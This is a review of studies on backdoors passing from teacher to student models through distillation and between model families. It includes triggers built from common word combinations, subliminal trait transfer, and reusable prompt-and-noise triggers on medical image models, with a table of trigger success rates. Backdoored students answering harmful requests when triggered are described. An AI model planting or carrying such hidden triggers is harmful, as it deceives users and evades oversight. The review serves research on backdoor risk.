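In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested whether a backdoor in the teacher transfers to a student trained on ordinary prompts. The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the final text.

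De Muri and colleagues began with six earlier backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. The teachers answered 10% to 93% of triggered requests, but the students answered less than 6%. Teacher and student were both versions of Llama 2 7B, so a difference in architecture cannot explain the failure. The researchers attribute it to the triggers, whose words hardly ever occurred in the distillation prompts, so the students were trained on almost no examples of the teacher's response to them.

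Their own backdoor responds to a combination of common words that rarely occur together. Each word on its own shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the hidden behaviour, and the student can learn from these shifts even though the teacher's answers look normal. The backdoor passed to the student more strongly when more prompts contained at least one of the words.

The following table shows how often students replied in French, or answered harmful requests, with and without the trigger. All figures are percentages.

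| Teacher and student | French, with trigger | French, without | Harmful answers, with trigger | Harmful answers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 62.8 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 68.6 | 3.3 | 20.7 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 49.7 | 1.7 | 63.3 | 45.3 |

The switch to French transferred to Mistral at least as well as to another Llama 2. The Mistral student gave harmful answers 20.7% of the time with the trigger and just as often without it, so there is no sign of a backdoor. Distillation had weakened its safety training in general. De Muri and colleagues describe their method as generalising well across model families, but of these two behaviours, only the switch to French supports that claim.

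Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are also similar transformers of about the same size. They differ much more in developer, pretraining data and starting weights than in architecture.

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes a related effect. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists acquired the preference too, although the lists never referred to owls. This worked mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, apparently because the two had the same starting weights.

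A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models begin at weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has moved by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any set of inputs, its outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ holds the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

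$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S^\top\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds, even if the architecture is identical. Cloud and colleagues confirmed this in small networks that classify handwritten digits, where the effect required the same random starting weights, not just the same architecture.

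The trait in that work had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. The numbers carried a signal that only a model with nearly the same weights could pick up. By contrast, the student models in De Muri and colleagues' French experiment learned an association between words and behaviour that was present in the teacher's probabilities, so any capable student could learn it.

*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys backdoors that interfere with a language model's reasoning. Hu and colleagues argue that backdoors which plant false rules in the reasoning have limited transferability in practice, because they need carefully engineered triggers and access to training or customisation data. Their argument is mainly about what an attacker can obtain, and they also describe one such attack, on code models, as model-agnostic.

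Backdoors can transfer between model families about as well as within one. The French backdoor had a success rate of 69% after passing from Llama 2 to Mistral, compared with 63% after passing to another Llama 2. The examples Muhamed and colleagues chose beat random ones in 7 of 12 comparisons outside the Llama family and 9 of 15 inside it, so changing family made little difference overall. Failed transfers between families should also be compared with transfers within one family, because six older backdoors failed to pass from a teacher to a student even when both were Llama 2.

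### Reusing a finished trigger on medical models

In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trigger could be reused between medical models that compare pictures with written descriptions. Hospitals can adapt such a model to a new task by learning a prompt, a short list of numbers placed before each class name, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The attacker learns a prompt and a faint noise pattern together on one model, using poisoned examples with false labels. The noise changes each pixel by at most 8/255, and every triggered picture also contains a small fixed patch. Khan and colleagues then used the prompt and trigger on another model without further training, whereas in all the work above, the second model trains on something the attacker has influenced.

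They measured the loss from transfer by subtracting the success rate of the borrowed prompt and trigger from that of a prompt and trigger made on the target model. For chest X-rays, the loss was less than 10 percentage points from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP but considerably larger in the other direction. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, two models for microscope images of tissue, the losses were roughly equal in both directions and depended on the dataset.

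BioMedCLIP may simply be easier to backdoor than MedCLIP, although Khan and colleagues interpret the X-ray results as asymmetric transfer. Their baseline figures come from *BAPLe*, the 2024 study in which Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues introduced the attack and trained a new prompt on each model. In that study, a plain BadNets patch succeeded 94–100% of the time on BioMedCLIP and only 28–51% on MedCLIP. Two other standard triggers also succeeded more often on BioMedCLIP on every dataset. The transferred trigger includes a patch too, so some of its success on BioMedCLIP may have little to do with the noise learned on MedCLIP.

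The four models also differ in their pretraining data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture. A borrowed prompt can also lower a model's accuracy on pictures without the trigger. On one of the tissue datasets, the attack's success rate barely fell, but accuracy on clean pictures fell substantially. If the prompt made the model choose the attacker's class for many clean pictures, the success rate would be high even if the trigger did nothing. Counting how often the model chose that class without the trigger would separate the trigger's effect from the prompt's.
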